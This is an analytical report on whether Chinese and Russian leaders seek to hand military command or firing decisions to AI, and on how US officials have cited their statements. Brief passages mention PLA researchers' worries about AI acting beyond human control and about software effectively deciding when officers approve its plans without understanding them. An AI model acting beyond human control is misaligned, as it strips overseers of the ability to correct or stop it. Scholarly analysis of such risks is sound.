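Some Chinese researchers envisage a more ambitious system. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study for the National Bureau of Asian Research in the United States, Nouwens (2025) finds that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command and control as the next major development after uncrewed systems. They imagine an eventual "command brain", which Nouwens considers a distant prospect. The researchers name obstacles including political risk, bias, unreliable systems, and a shortage of talent and trustworthy data.

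Simulation is one way to address the shortage of data. The PLA has little recent combat experience, so it wants better war games to train its officers, and the same games can produce training data for a command brain. Defense One (2025) describes one such program, "War Skull", whose second generation dates from 2020 and can adapt its strategy to different opponents. Defense One adds that the program's value in real combat is uncertain, partly because complex situations are unpredictable.

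The project that sounds most like machine command, an "AI commander", also comes from war games. The South China Morning Post reported that a team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College built it to imitate a human commander's experience, thinking and even flaws. It has supreme command authority in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA, but the team confines it to the laboratory.

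The program had supreme authority only over simulated units. The experiment shows that PLA researchers are willing to study a machine in the top position, and its confinement to simulation suggests that they also see the danger. Moving such a program into a real headquarters would be a large step, because it learns the assumptions of the people who wrote the simulation, such as how often missiles hit or how quickly a surprised enemy recovers. If those assumptions are wrong, millions of games will train the program for a war unlike any it would actually face. The PLA has few real battles against which to check them.

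### Reasons to distrust officers

In 2015, before these projects, Robert Work raised the idea that authoritarian leaders might prefer machines to their own officers. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul apply it to China in *China's AI Arsenal*. They write that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. They argue that the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems as alternatives to a weak and inexperienced officer corps.

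Doubts about an officer's competence and doubts about his or her loyalty call for different remedies. The PLA itself has documented the doubts about competence. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or deal with the unexpected. A company could promise to improve almost all of these skills with software. But Wang and colleagues treat the use of advanced AI to make up for weak commanders as a question for the future, not as current practice.

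The purges reflect these doubts about loyalty. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. According to Lim, they were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. The commission normally has seven members. By Lim's account in August 2026, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remained, the latter a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim also cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

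A leadership that removes so many commanders may well look for something to compensate for them. Nouwens similarly suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, leaders could seek AI-enabled command to get around potential disloyalty. But both this suggestion and the one in *Foreign Affairs* are about what leaders might do, and the procurement record supports them less than it seems to.

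China's interest in decision-support software is weak evidence that its leaders distrust their officers, mainly because militaries with quite different relations between leaders and officers buy the same kind of software. Probasco and colleagues mention the American Maven Smart System, the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta. The requests in the CSET study also predate the January 2026 investigations, so that round of purges cannot have caused them, although Xi had removed senior officers earlier.

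Requests for tools to monitor people point more directly to distrust. Probasco and colleagues found requests for tools to screen the online activity of thousands of people, detect gambling in their payment records, and score "personnel" by the dangerous websites they had registered on. They could not always tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians, but they think some of the tools may be for finding insider threats. If so, the PLA is using AI to monitor its people while leaving them in their jobs.

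### Central control, staff work and machine authority

The claim that China may replace officers with AI can mean three different things. In a regional air-defence headquarters, for example, a colonel and 30 staff officers might direct a dozen batteries. If AI combined the radar data from every region, a more senior commander in Beijing could take over the colonel's job of telling each battery what to engage. Alternatively, the colonel could keep that decision while software replaced most of the staff officers by estimating the threat and drafting plans. Only the third arrangement would give a machine authority, because software would assign targets and fire under rules written in advance, with no person approving individual shots.

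*How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a RAND study of Chinese writings on "mission command", in which senior officers state the aim and junior officers decide how to achieve it. Some PLA researchers want mission command because future wars will demand so many quick decisions. But Beijing strongly prefers to keep political control through a centralized command, so the RAND researchers expect the PLA to adopt mission command unevenly and incompletely.

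They describe three possible futures: the PLA embraces mission command, keeps centralized command, or ends up somewhere in between. In the intermediate case, mid-level commanders do not trust their subordinates, and senior commanders make more use of "skip-echelon command", giving orders directly to units several levels below them. AI could make this easier, because a general cannot follow a hundred units at once, but software could summarize their reports and pick out the urgent ones. Lim's two explanations for the empty seats on the commission both involve power moving to one person, Xi. Either he accepts some loss of readiness in exchange for political reliability, or he considers the commission increasingly ceremonial because operational authority now runs through him and his personal staff.

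The purchases are best suited to staff work. They include software that merges intelligence, forecasts events and drafts plans, as staff officers do. Defense One describes a similar tool, "Aiwu LLM+", from a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University. It adds language models and virtual assistants to command information systems and helps with task planning. The PLA is also trying to prepare its people to use such tools. *PLA Daily* has compared new equipment to a violin, which depends on the skill of the player. Wang and colleagues found proposals for standard AI courses and for case libraries on working with machines, and in June 2025 the PLA announced a new university under its Information Support Force to train technical officers. The PLA would have less reason to train officers this way if it planned to do without them.

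However, staff software can take over a decision that formally belongs to an officer. An officer's approval is a check on the software only if the officer can tell a good plan from a bad one, and the first of the "five incapables" is an inability to judge the situation independently. Software looks more useful when officers are weak, but weak officers are also less able to catch its mistakes. If an officer accepts 99 of the software's 100 plans without understanding them, the software is making most of the decisions, although no order has given it that authority. Distrust of officers is more likely to lead to machine command in this way than through a decision in Beijing to put a computer in charge.

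Direct evidence that leaders prefer machine authority is the weakest. If they wanted machines because machines are loyal, researchers should be studying how to guarantee that loyalty, since people write the software and others could tamper with it. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles about developing "politically reliable" AI, even though other Chinese agencies regulate the political content of AI output. They suggest that the PLA may assume any AI it uses is reliable. Secret work on the subject is also possible, but the published literature does not suggest that leaders have thought hard about replacing their officers with more obedient machines.

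A leader might still choose the machine in one situation, when communications with headquarters fail. Central control depends on those communications, and American forces have traditionally attacked an enemy's command and control. Once the link to Beijing is lost, either an officer on the spot decides what to do or a machine follows prewritten rules. A leader who fears independent officers more than software errors could prefer the machine, because headquarters wrote its rules. The "micro decision centres" in the November 2026 *PLA Daily* essay would suit such a leader, since they keep fighting without headquarters but stay within its rules. Central control and machine authority could then grow together.

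This is speculation about motives, and so far the PLA has instead let officers in some units decide more for themselves. According to Air Force Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns*, which reports on the RAND research, mission command has appeared in select units such as special operations forces and warships in distant waters. Headquarters would find these units hard to direct closely.

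### Fearful reports and unreliable machines

Lim often argues both sides of this debate. Lim suspects that Xi is betting on AI to offset the damage from the purges, but expects the bet to go badly. One reason is that *PLA Daily* publishes almost no support for replacing commanders and repeatedly assures readers that people make the final decisions. Lim argues that if AI is replacing commanders, the leadership is imposing the change against the military's stated position.

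The newspaper's silence is not strong evidence, however. An article saying that machines should replace officers because the Party distrusts them would insult readers and embarrass Xi, so *PLA Daily* would be unlikely to print it even if it were true. Lim acknowledges this limit. The repeated assurance does give officers an approved text to cite if someone tries to take their authority away.

Lim's argument about data is stronger. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report good news, and AI that learns from their reports will learn the same falsehoods. Suppose ten brigades have 100 vehicles each, and each brigade reports that 90 are ready when only 60 are. Planning software will build an operation around 900 vehicles when only 600 are available. A better algorithm would not help, because it would use the same false numbers. The software might even make matters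 worse, since a neat plan can look more trustworthy than the reports behind it.

The leadership knows that units misreport. In late 2025 the commission issued new disciplinary rules warning units not to fake combat readiness or invent training results. *PLA Daily* discusses bad training data at length, but Lim found no article that connected it with officers' fear of the purges. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes a similar weakness in intelligence, which subordinates filter to suit their leaders.

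A determined leadership could get around some of this by collecting data without asking officers. A vehicle that transmits the condition of its engine gives its commander less room to exaggerate, and PLA researchers are working on AI that predicts when equipment will fail. Distrust could therefore increase demand for sensors as well as AI. But someone still has to maintain the sensors honestly, and no sensor measures whether a brigade has trained well or will hold together under fire.

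Chinese experts also doubt the machines. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), CSET's Sam Bresnick, who also co-wrote the procurement study, read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed barriers to military AI. The writers worried about cyber security, communications in a high-intensity war, poor military data, and weak standards and testing. Many feared that insufficiently trustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on their own side.

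These doubts are evidence against the view that the Chinese military is eager to hand over to machines, but the evidence is limited. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed barriers, so the sample doesn't indicate how common such doubts are. PLA-affiliated authors wrote only 20 of the articles, all of which are several years old, and AI has improved greatly since. Still, Wang and colleagues found comparable worries in the literature of 2024 and 2025. PLA authors wrote about "hallucinations", in which a model presents invented information as fact, and "information cocoons", in which users stop looking beyond what the system shows them. Some feared errors so unlike human ones that nobody would think to check for them.

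Wang and colleagues found little in the newer literature about two larger dangers, escalation and AI acting beyond human control. They could not tell whether PLA researchers were uninterested in these subjects, left them to civilians or discussed them in secret. However, scholars at the National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country", presumably the United States, to intervene abroad. The *PLA Daily* essays of August and November 2026, which appeared after the period RAND studied, contained similar warnings about military AI in general.

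False reporting and unreliable software hold back different uses of AI. As Lim notes, false reporting does the most harm to systems that depend on what people write down, such as tools for planning and assessing readiness. A leader who distrusts his commanders would want those tools most. False reporting does little harm to systems that learn from sensors, so it would hardly restrain the PLA from automating an air-defence battery, which uses radar data. The main obstacle to that is unreliable software, which better technology could fix even if Xi's trust in his officers did not change.

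## What have Russian leaders said about autonomous forces?

Russian officials have usually announced particular machines, such as sentry robots, combat vehicles and drones, whereas Chinese leaders speak of intelligentization in general terms. The Russian officials often make bold claims about what the machines will do without saying clearly who will decide to fire. When they and Russian military writers did describe the controls, they nearly always described a person operating the weapon.

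### Gerasimov's robotic formations

General Valery Gerasimov became chief of Russia's General Staff in November 2012, and early the next year he addressed the Academy of Military Sciences, a body of military theorists. *Gerasimov Appeals for Military Science to Forge New Forms of Combat* (McDermott, 2019) describes that speech as an appeal to military scientists for foresight. Gerasimov addresses the academy every year and often asks it for new ideas, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Military Science Promotes Innovation in Future Warfare*. These speeches are therefore a better guide to what the General Staff wants studied than to what it has decided to build.

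Gerasimov expected the battlefield to fill with "walking, crawling, jumping and flying robots". In the English text on the quotations site Quotewise, he added that in the near future "it is possible to create fully robotic formations" that could fight independently. In December 2015, Robert Work quoted another translation, "it is possible that a complete roboticized unit will be created", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon is Nervous about Russian and Chinese Killer Robots*. In both versions, Gerasimov says only that such a unit is possible. Here he describes how war might change, but does not announce a Russian programme or specify whether Russia or an opponent would field the first robotic formation.

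The words "independent" and "robotic" are also ambiguous. A tank brigade can fight independently, meaning without help from neighbouring units, and still have a commander. A Russian military "robot" need not decide anything for itself. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021), a study for the US Army, collects Russian definitions of the word. In 2015 Igor Denisov, a deputy director of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation, counted both remote-controlled platforms and systems that make decisions automatically as robots. In 2016 a panel of Russian experts wrote that the first generation of robots, machines under human control, was still the most widespread. By these definitions, a formation of a hundred armed vehicles would be fully robotic even if each had a human operator controlling it from a truck ten kilometres behind.

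Some Russian officers took up the idea of robot units. In 2017 A. Kalistratov published diagrams of a robot battalion and a robot regiment in Russia's *Army Journal*. These units, still only proposals four years after Gerasimov's speech, could cover gaps in a defensive line, block assaults or wait in reserve.

### Sentries for the missile sites

On 12 March 2014 a Russian defence ministry spokesman, Major Dmitry Andreyev, said that the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate the country's land-based nuclear missiles, had begun testing mobile robots and would station them at five launch sites that year. Sputnik's *Russian Military to Deploy Security Bots at Missile Bases* (2014) reported that the robots would patrol, "detect and destroy stationary or moving targets" and give fire support to the human guards. In the reported remarks, Andreyev did not say whether a person would approve each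 shot.

Defense One later described these robots as able to select and destroy targets "with no human in or on the loop", but Russian accounts from 2014 described a robot operated by people. In April a Russian television programme showed the robot, called Taifun-M. People would operate it over a secure wireless link, with an autonomous AI system only "in the future", according to Army Recognition's *Russian army to use unmanned ground robot Taifun-M* (2014). In August Andreyev called it a "remote-controlled firing system" and said the military would start training robot operators the next year, as The Moscow Times' *Battle Robots to Guard Russian Missile Silos by 2020* (2014) reported. Defense One's description may have come from mistaking the planned autonomous mode for the current one.

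The schedule slipped as well. By August the ministry expected to finish tests at the end of 2014 and deploy the robots by 2020. In January 2015 it was still preparing for trials, according to The Moscow Times (2015). A stationary sentry passed its trials in 2016 at Kozelsk, south of Moscow, where it defended a silo against mock saboteurs. An operator controlled it remotely, according to Army Recognition's *Russian Strategic Missile Force has tested new armed silo robot* (2016). In October of that year an officer of the missile forces said that they had finished testing one guard robot, a small armed tractor, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Rocket Troops Get Heavily Armed Robot* (2016). The officer said it "knows how to detect targets", which is a much smaller task than deciding to shoot at them.

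The Kozelsk sentry's ability to fire in "both automatic and semi-automatic mode" suggests more autonomy. For a machine gun, these terms normally describe whether it fires continuously or one shot per trigger pull. But Army Recognition also applied them to the way a mobile guard robot eliminates targets, which sounds more like a choice between software and an operator. If so, the designers had built in a setting that needed no approval. Whether the robot had standing authority would then depend on which setting its crews normally used, which is unclear from the public accounts.

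A fenced missile site is one of the easier places to let a ground robot fire by itself, because the boundary is clear and few people pass by. If the missile forces kept an operator even there, they probably would not have trusted the robot to choose targets in a town. But an accident beside nuclear missiles could be especially serious, so the missile forces may have been more cautious than other branches.

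### Promises from Popov, Putin and Shoigu

In February 2016 Pavel Popov, a deputy defence minister, went further than Gerasimov had. He told a Russian newspaper that the army's robotization programme would introduce combat robots able to act independently on the battlefield, and that a single control system would run special robot units. The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016) also reported the more cautious view of Viktor Murakhovsky, a military expert, that any serious "leap forward" in robotics depended on artificial intelligence. Popov's words could describe a robot that chooses its own targets or one that only navigates by itself.

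President Vladimir Putin made his best-known remark on AI in September 2017, when he told school pupils that whoever leads in developing it will rule the world. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) cites the researcher Julian Nocetti's argument that Putin was responding to the national AI plan China had published that summer. Putin was talking about leading in AI, which does not require delegating decisions to it. In 2020 he called AI development a military priority for countering American and NATO advantages. Two years later the defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces.

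Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, told a public forum on 15 March 2018 that combat robots could enter serial production that year. He was answering an audience member who had asked whether soldiers might soon become pilots and coordinators of remote-controlled equipment. Shoigu said this was "already a reality" and that the army's drones had increased from 160 a few years earlier to almost 1,800, according to Interfax's *Shoigu announces plans to begin serial production of combat robots in 2018* (2018). He was therefore describing soldiers who still controlled the equipment but did so away from the fighting.

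### An unmanned force full of people

In December 2024 Shoigu's successor, Andrei Belousov, announced a separate branch of the military for unmanned systems, and in June 2025 Putin called for its rapid development. On 12 November 2025 Colonel Sergei Ishtuganov, deputy head of the new Unmanned Systems Forces, said that the branch had a command structure and working regiments. In December 2025 the commander of the missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said that they had more than doubled their drone fleet that year and planned to add drones for reconnaissance and strikes (TASS, *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces to be equipped with modern UAVs*). Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that Russia was forming unmanned units in every service and described today's Russian drones as simple and mass-produced (Välisluureamet, *Venemaa kohandab relvajõude mehitamata süsteemide sõjaks*, 2026, "Russia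 adapts its armed forces for a war of unmanned systems").

An "unmanned" vehicle has nobody on board, but a person may still control it. By a Ukrainian estimate, the new branch had 114,000 personnel in May 2026, and most of its equipment was drones, many of which a pilot steers through a camera. The branch's rapid recruitment suggests that Russia still depends heavily on human operators. Jamming gives Russia a reason to let software guide a drone when the radio link fails, but Russia also uses drones on fibre-optic cables, which keep the pilot connected.

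The shortage of operators could become a reason to delegate decisions to software. *Роботизация поля боя* ("Robotization of the battlefield"), an unofficial Russian slide presentation of 19 March 2026, predicts that a force's reach will grow exponentially once it overcomes the limit on "objects per operator". One operator would coordinate machines over hundreds of kilometres through a network of drones. Software would have to make many of the small decisions, even if nobody intended to remove people from the loop. The same applies to the system the PLA requested to control more than 80 aircraft.

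### Russia's position at the United Nations

Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) report in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* that Russia has firmly opposed any legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, calling it premature and unnecessary. They define these as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Those talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty there.

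Russia has accepted human involvement as a general principle but rejects making it a legal duty. In 2019 the states in the talks agreed on 11 guiding principles, including one on ensuring human-machine interaction. Russia could have blocked the agreement but did not. The principles are not binding, and the one on interaction covers both a person in the loop and a person on the loop. Governments still disagreed in 2023 about what counts as "appropriate" or "meaningful" human control.

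A government may consider a treaty premature because it believes the weapons are too immature to regulate, or unnecessary because it believes existing law is enough. Both objections could be sincere, but they would also suit a government that wanted to keep its options open. Russia's position is good evidence that it wants the freedom to develop autonomous weapons, but weak evidence that it has fielded any, because states with different practices also resist new rules. The United States has been sceptical of global regulation too, and China supports a ban but defines the banned weapons narrowly.

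### Particular weapons instead of a new stage of war

Puranen and Kukkola compared what Russian and Chinese military writers expect of AI. They collected texts from January 2014 to October 2024, marked the references to AI and grouped them by theme. They used these themes to derive each country's "core assumptions", the shared beliefs about war that its writers rely on. The Russian material came mainly from military and foreign-policy journals, while the Chinese material also included whole books.

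They found seven Russian assumptions, about AI in command and control, robots, cheap ways to offset a stronger rival, information superiority, a jump in military power, nuclear deterrence and national sovereignty. The six Chinese assumptions cover robots, command systems and military power too, but they also include a reorganization of armed forces, a contest over how people think, and a blurring of war and peace.

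The PLA and the Party leadership define an official "form of warfare", with intelligentized warfare as the next one. The main difference in Russia is that military writers have no agreed equivalent. Their Soviet predecessors had one, which divided modern war into revolutions based on mechanization, nuclear weapons and information technology, but several theories have competed since the Soviet collapse. Most Russian writers now treat AI as a powerful addition to older ideas about weapons and information. Some claim that AI could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective.

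Russian writers generally expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop. The Chinese writers Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng look much further ahead. They expect AI to handle routine work such as intelligence analysis until about 2030, and drones and small swarms to fight with their commanders increasingly out of the loop around the 2050s. At some unspecified later date, they expect artificial general intelligence to command whole formations and decide how to design and conduct operations.

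Puranen and Kukkola found that Russian writers usually give AI a supporting role in command and rarely endorse merging human and machine intelligence. The same writers expect more autonomy in weapons than in command, and predict robots that will choose a target, attack it and cooperate in swarms. Durnev and Kryukov, of the Russian Academy of Missile and Artillery Sciences, likewise expect armies to use autonomous land, air and sea weapons in large numbers at the tactical level.

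Russia's circumstances explain some of this. Marcinek and Han (2023) note in *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* that some Russian strategists would rather find a cheaper counter to rivals' capabilities than match them, and robots are one candidate. Russian writers also worry that AI could help an enemy destroy Russia's nuclear forces or leadership in a first strike, so they tend to see it as a threat, while Chinese writers see a chance to leap ahead. The war in Ukraine has turned Russian thinking back toward large conventional wars, and many Russian scholars cite it as proof of what AI can do for drones, artillery and air defence. Puranen and Kukkola, however, consider AI still "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" in that war.

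Some of the contrast may come from the sources, because a book has more room for visions of 2050 than a journal article. Grouping texts by theme also does not show how many writers hold each view. Puranen and Kukkola add that Russia's theoretical debates do not fully match how its armed forces prepare. Even so, the difference between an officially defined form of warfare and a set of competing theories probably does not result from the choice of sources.

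### Announced systems and their authority

Russian forces obtained armed ground robots and large numbers of drones, though sometimes years late. The more autonomous projects are harder to find in service. A Chatham House table based on 2021 data lists ranges for drones such as the Orlan-10, but only "to be determined" for the Molniya swarm and the Grom, a drone meant to accompany crewed aircraft. According to a 2017 *Army Journal* article, robots were expected to make up 30 percent of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025. A Chinese author later gave the same figure as an estimate for Russia. The figure would be hard to check because it depends on whether a cheap drone counts as much as a tank.

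The best evidence on authority comes from the Russian specialists in Thomas's study. Two of them wrote in 2019 that the military trusted only a human, working by remote control, to decide whether to open fire. Others described Unikum, a system that can control ten robots at once. It assigns them roles, sends them to good positions and searches for targets, but an operator is responsible for the attack. The same specialists also described a future "intelligent" robot that would organize its own actions in combat, leaving people with passive control and perhaps decisions about the operation as a whole.

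A foreign reader could reasonably infer that Russia is willing in principle to let weapons choose their own targets once the technology is good enough. Its specialists describe full autonomy as a goal, and its diplomats have resisted laws that might forbid it. The evidence that Russia had given its ground robots standing authority to fire by 2019 is much weaker, and there is almost none that its leaders want a machine to command troops. But the 2019 evidence is old. AI has improved greatly since then, and a wartime army can change its firing procedures without telling anyone. A new procedure that let an operator approve a whole area instead of a single target would be stronger evidence of delegation than another promise of independent robots from a minister.

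## How do American planners use Chinese and Russian statements?

American officials have cited Chinese and Russian statements to ask for money for AI research, to oppose a treaty against autonomous weapons, and to contrast their own military's reliance on people with a rival's supposed preference for machines. They have seldom cited them to argue that the United States should let machines decide whom to kill. The Pentagon's formal reports on China describe the use of AI to support decisions and speed them up. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that China or Russia wants machines to replace people, which comes mostly from speeches, retired officers and one passage in an Army paper.

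### Work's hypothesis

Robert Work, who later set up the Project Maven team, made the best-known version of the stronger claim on 14 December 2015. He was speaking at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to promote the Pentagon's "third offset strategy". An offset strategy uses better technology and new ways of fighting to make up for an opponent's strengths, instead of matching them. The United States had offset the size of the Soviet army with battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. Work thought that Russia and China were catching up in guided weapons, and he wanted the next advantage to come from AI and autonomy.

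In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) said adversaries were "already contemplating this move", citing China's heavy investment in robotics and autonomy and General Gerasimov's talk of a fully robotic unit. Later in the speech he returned to Gerasimov and offered "a hypothesis" that authoritarian regimes that regard people as the weak link would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". Work thus attributes to Russia and China a wish to give machines authority, which goes well beyond decision support.

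Work then asked himself how he knew this, and answered that the Soviets had conceived of their "reconnaissance strike complex" as completely automated. Such a complex links sensors to long-range precision weapons, so that a force can hit a target soon after finding it. Earlier in the speech, Work had said that the Soviets used the same term for American precision weapons. The Soviet plan is relevant because it came from an authoritarian state, but it is a single case, and it was a plan, not a working system. Work also did not show that the planners wanted automation because they distrusted their officers. They may simply have wanted speed. Any military that needs fifteen minutes to approve a strike, whatever its form of government, will miss a missile launcher that moves every ten.

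A fair test of the hypothesis would compare democracies and authoritarian states that face similar threats. Work's own example of useful automation came from a democracy, Israel. Its Iron Dome air-defence system "essentially takes over", he said, working out which incoming missiles will land on empty ground and ignoring those. He believed only humans should decide to use lethal force, but he also wanted machines to protect American forces from attacks at machine speed.

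Work also allowed that the competition might instead lead authoritarian militaries to give their people more initiative, which he thought would help the United States in the long run by making those militaries more democratic. But when asked whether the American advantage would last, he said that a rival who empowered junior leaders better than the United States did would be "a problem". According to Air Force Times, RAND, which has studied Chinese interest in mission command, expects that a PLA that fully embraced it would decide faster and cope better when its communications and sensors were degraded. Those are two of the main benefits that militaries hope to get from automation, so China could also pursue them by giving junior leaders more authority.

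Work used the supposed Russian and Chinese preference for machines as a reason both to spend more on AI and to trust American soldiers. He argued for American AI that would make people more effective, and said the 2017 budget would probably include $12 billion to $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations to test his ideas. Nextgov's *Pentagon wants to go all-in on automation* (2015) reported his prediction that tech-savvy people from a democracy would "kick the crap out of" those who grew up under an authoritarian regime.

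On 30 March 2016, at a Washington Post forum, Work promised that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine. According to the NZ Herald, he worried that other countries might, and suggested that authoritarian regimes could like autonomous weapons because they keep the power to act in the hands of a few leaders. He had given a slightly different reason in 2015. A leader who thinks soldiers are incompetent may want a weapon that makes better decisions than they do, but one who wants to concentrate power may prefer a weapon that headquarters controls remotely, and would accept an autonomous one only if headquarters wrote its rules.

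Work made an exception for events too fast for people to react to, such as cyber and electronic warfare, but the two published versions of his wording differ. In the NZ Herald's version, these are the only cases in which the United States will delegate "a machine authority", which could mean letting software block a cyberattack without killing anyone. In the Pentagon's own news report, *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War*, Pellerin (2016) inserted a word in brackets, so that Work speaks of delegating "[such] authority". Since Work's previous sentence was about lethal authority, the exception in this version seems to cover killing. Pellerin's report also leaves out Work's remarks about authoritarian regimes.

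### How Gerasimov's sentence changed

Gerasimov's line about robotic units shows how a qualified statement can become a firm one. In the published Russian text of his 2013 speech to the Academy of Military Sciences, he then asked how to fight a robotized enemy and which robots Russia would need.

| Stage | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov, 2013 | "возможно создание полностью роботизированных формирований" (the creation of fully robotic formations is possible) | The original, followed by questions for researchers |
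| Work quotes him, December 2015 | "it is possible that a fully roboticized unit will be created" | The questions are gone |
| Work draws on the quotation later in the speech | Authoritarian regimes will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" | A technical possibility now illustrates a political preference |
| Defense One's summary line | "Russia is preparing for all-robot fighting units" | "Possible" is gone, and a forecast has become a Russian programme |

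The translation is sound, although "it is possible that a unit will be created" sounds slightly more like a forecast than the Russian does. Work kept the word "possible" when he quoted the sentence, but he described it as something Gerasimov had "recently said", nearly three years after the speech. He also left out the questions, which would have shown his audience that Gerasimov was thinking about enemy robots as well as Russian ones. Work's paraphrase, that Russia was preparing to fight on a "roboticized" battlefield, was still fair, since an army can prepare for such a battlefield by learning to destroy robots.

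The largest change came in the press. Defense One printed the quotation with its qualifier, but a reader who saw only the headline and summary would have thought Russia was preparing all-robot units. The article's first sentence also referred to Russian efforts to develop robots "capable of independently carrying out military operations", as if Gerasimov had described a project already under way. Gerasimov had not said who would control the robots, so no clause about human control was dropped, but each later version made it easier to assume that nobody would control them.

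Part of the problem may be that Western readers had limited access to the original text. *The Evolving Nature of Russia's Way of War* (2019) points out that Western accounts call the speech "The Value of Foresight", which is not its title in the academy's journal, and infers that most analysts never saw the journal. That is plausible, but a Russian defence newspaper also published a version, so analysts may have read the whole argument there. Stefanovich (2019) raised a more basic objection in The Moscow Times, arguing that the "Gerasimov Doctrine" Western writers discussed had never existed, and described Gerasimov's 2019 address to the academy as a review of global trends with a few Russian examples.

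### The commission's case against a ban

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president, published its final report in March 2021. At a public meeting that month, Work, the commission's vice-chair, said that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort", according to The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds*.

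*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, found "little evidence" that American rivals had equally rigorous procedures for controlling autonomous weapons. Since 2012, a public Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Russia and China had published nothing equivalent, and the chapter said that any procedures they had were secret.

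This is a reasonable criticism of Russian and Chinese secrecy, but the commissioners went further and wrote that rivals had "demonstrated" that they were unlikely to follow the same ethical and legal standards. Their Russian example was Russia's use in Syria of poorly performing ground vehicles with limited autonomy. That suggests carelessness about testing but does not show that the vehicles chose whom to shoot. Their Chinese example was the Blowfish A3, an exported drone that its maker, Ziyan, advertised as capable of autonomous lethal strikes.

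Defense Secretary Mark Esper was already citing Chinese and Russian claims about autonomous weapons in 2020. According to The National Interest's *Would Russia Or China Unleash AI Weapons Without Human Control*, Esper said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "they claim" could carry out lethal targeted strikes. He also said that Moscow had announced autonomous systems for vehicles, aircraft, nuclear submarines and command and control, and that he expected Russia to use them in future combat zones. The qualifier "they claim" matters because arms companies benefit from making their drones sound as capable as possible. An advertisement shows what the company thinks customers want, but it does not establish that the drone works as advertised or that the PLA would let it fire without approval.

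The commissioners used their low opinion of rivals' procedures to argue against a global ban on autonomous weapons. They wrote that Russian or Chinese promises would probably be "empty", so a treaty would restrain mainly the countries that obey international law. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* criticized this argument for turning distrust of China and Russia into a reason for the United States to race ahead.

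Besides distrust, the case against a ban rested on problems that would remain even if every government were sincere. Governments had failed to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, and the commissioners saw no practical way to verify compliance. Inspectors would have to read the code inside a weapon, which no military would want to show them. Even if one did, a drone that waited for human approval during the inspection could receive different software the next day.

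The commissioners were less consistent about promises that nobody can verify. They wanted the United States to affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. They conceded that such pledges "would not be verifiable" but argued that they could still be stabilizing, because a country confident about its rivals has less reason to build risky systems itself. If that is true of nuclear command, it might be true to some extent of other weapons. The two cases still differ, because a nuclear launch is much easier to define than an autonomous weapon, and the nuclear pledge would only affirm a policy the United States already had.

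In a footnote to the nuclear recommendation in NSCAI's online summary, the commissioners gave a more careful version of Work's hypothesis. They wrote that countries may delegate launch authority if their leaders trust machines more than humans to carry out launch orders. They did not claim that any leader had made this choice, and they doubted that a political agreement could do much about it.

The NSCAI commissioners also defended delegating a good deal to American AI. They wrote that once a person has authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the later steps can run autonomously while that person remains accountable. They called requiring a person to approve every step "neither realistic nor desirable". Their position is close to the formula in Chinese military writing that people set the goals and AI carries them out. In *AI and Warfare*, another chapter of the same report,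 they wanted a human-centred approach to remain the standard for the foreseeable future, but they also expected people to delegate "increasingly complex tasks" to AI, a prediction that a Chinese analyst could quote on its own.

### The Pentagon's reports on China

Congress requires the Pentagon to report each year on China's military. The 2024 edition came out on 18 December (Department of Defense, *2024 China Military Power Report*, 2024) and the 2025 edition on 23 December (Erickson, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, 2025). No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, which is consistent with those dates.

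Both editions are more restrained than Work's hypothesis. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2024) describes intelligentized warfare as a bigger role for AI and other newer tools, such as quantum computers and large-scale data analysis, "at every level of warfare". The PLA wanted AI in its information and command systems to process reconnaissance data, recognize targets automatically and support commanders' decisions. Automatic target recognition is a step toward automatic firing, but the Pentagon did not say that the PLA wanted to combine the two. It noted that limited access to Western technology could slow China down.

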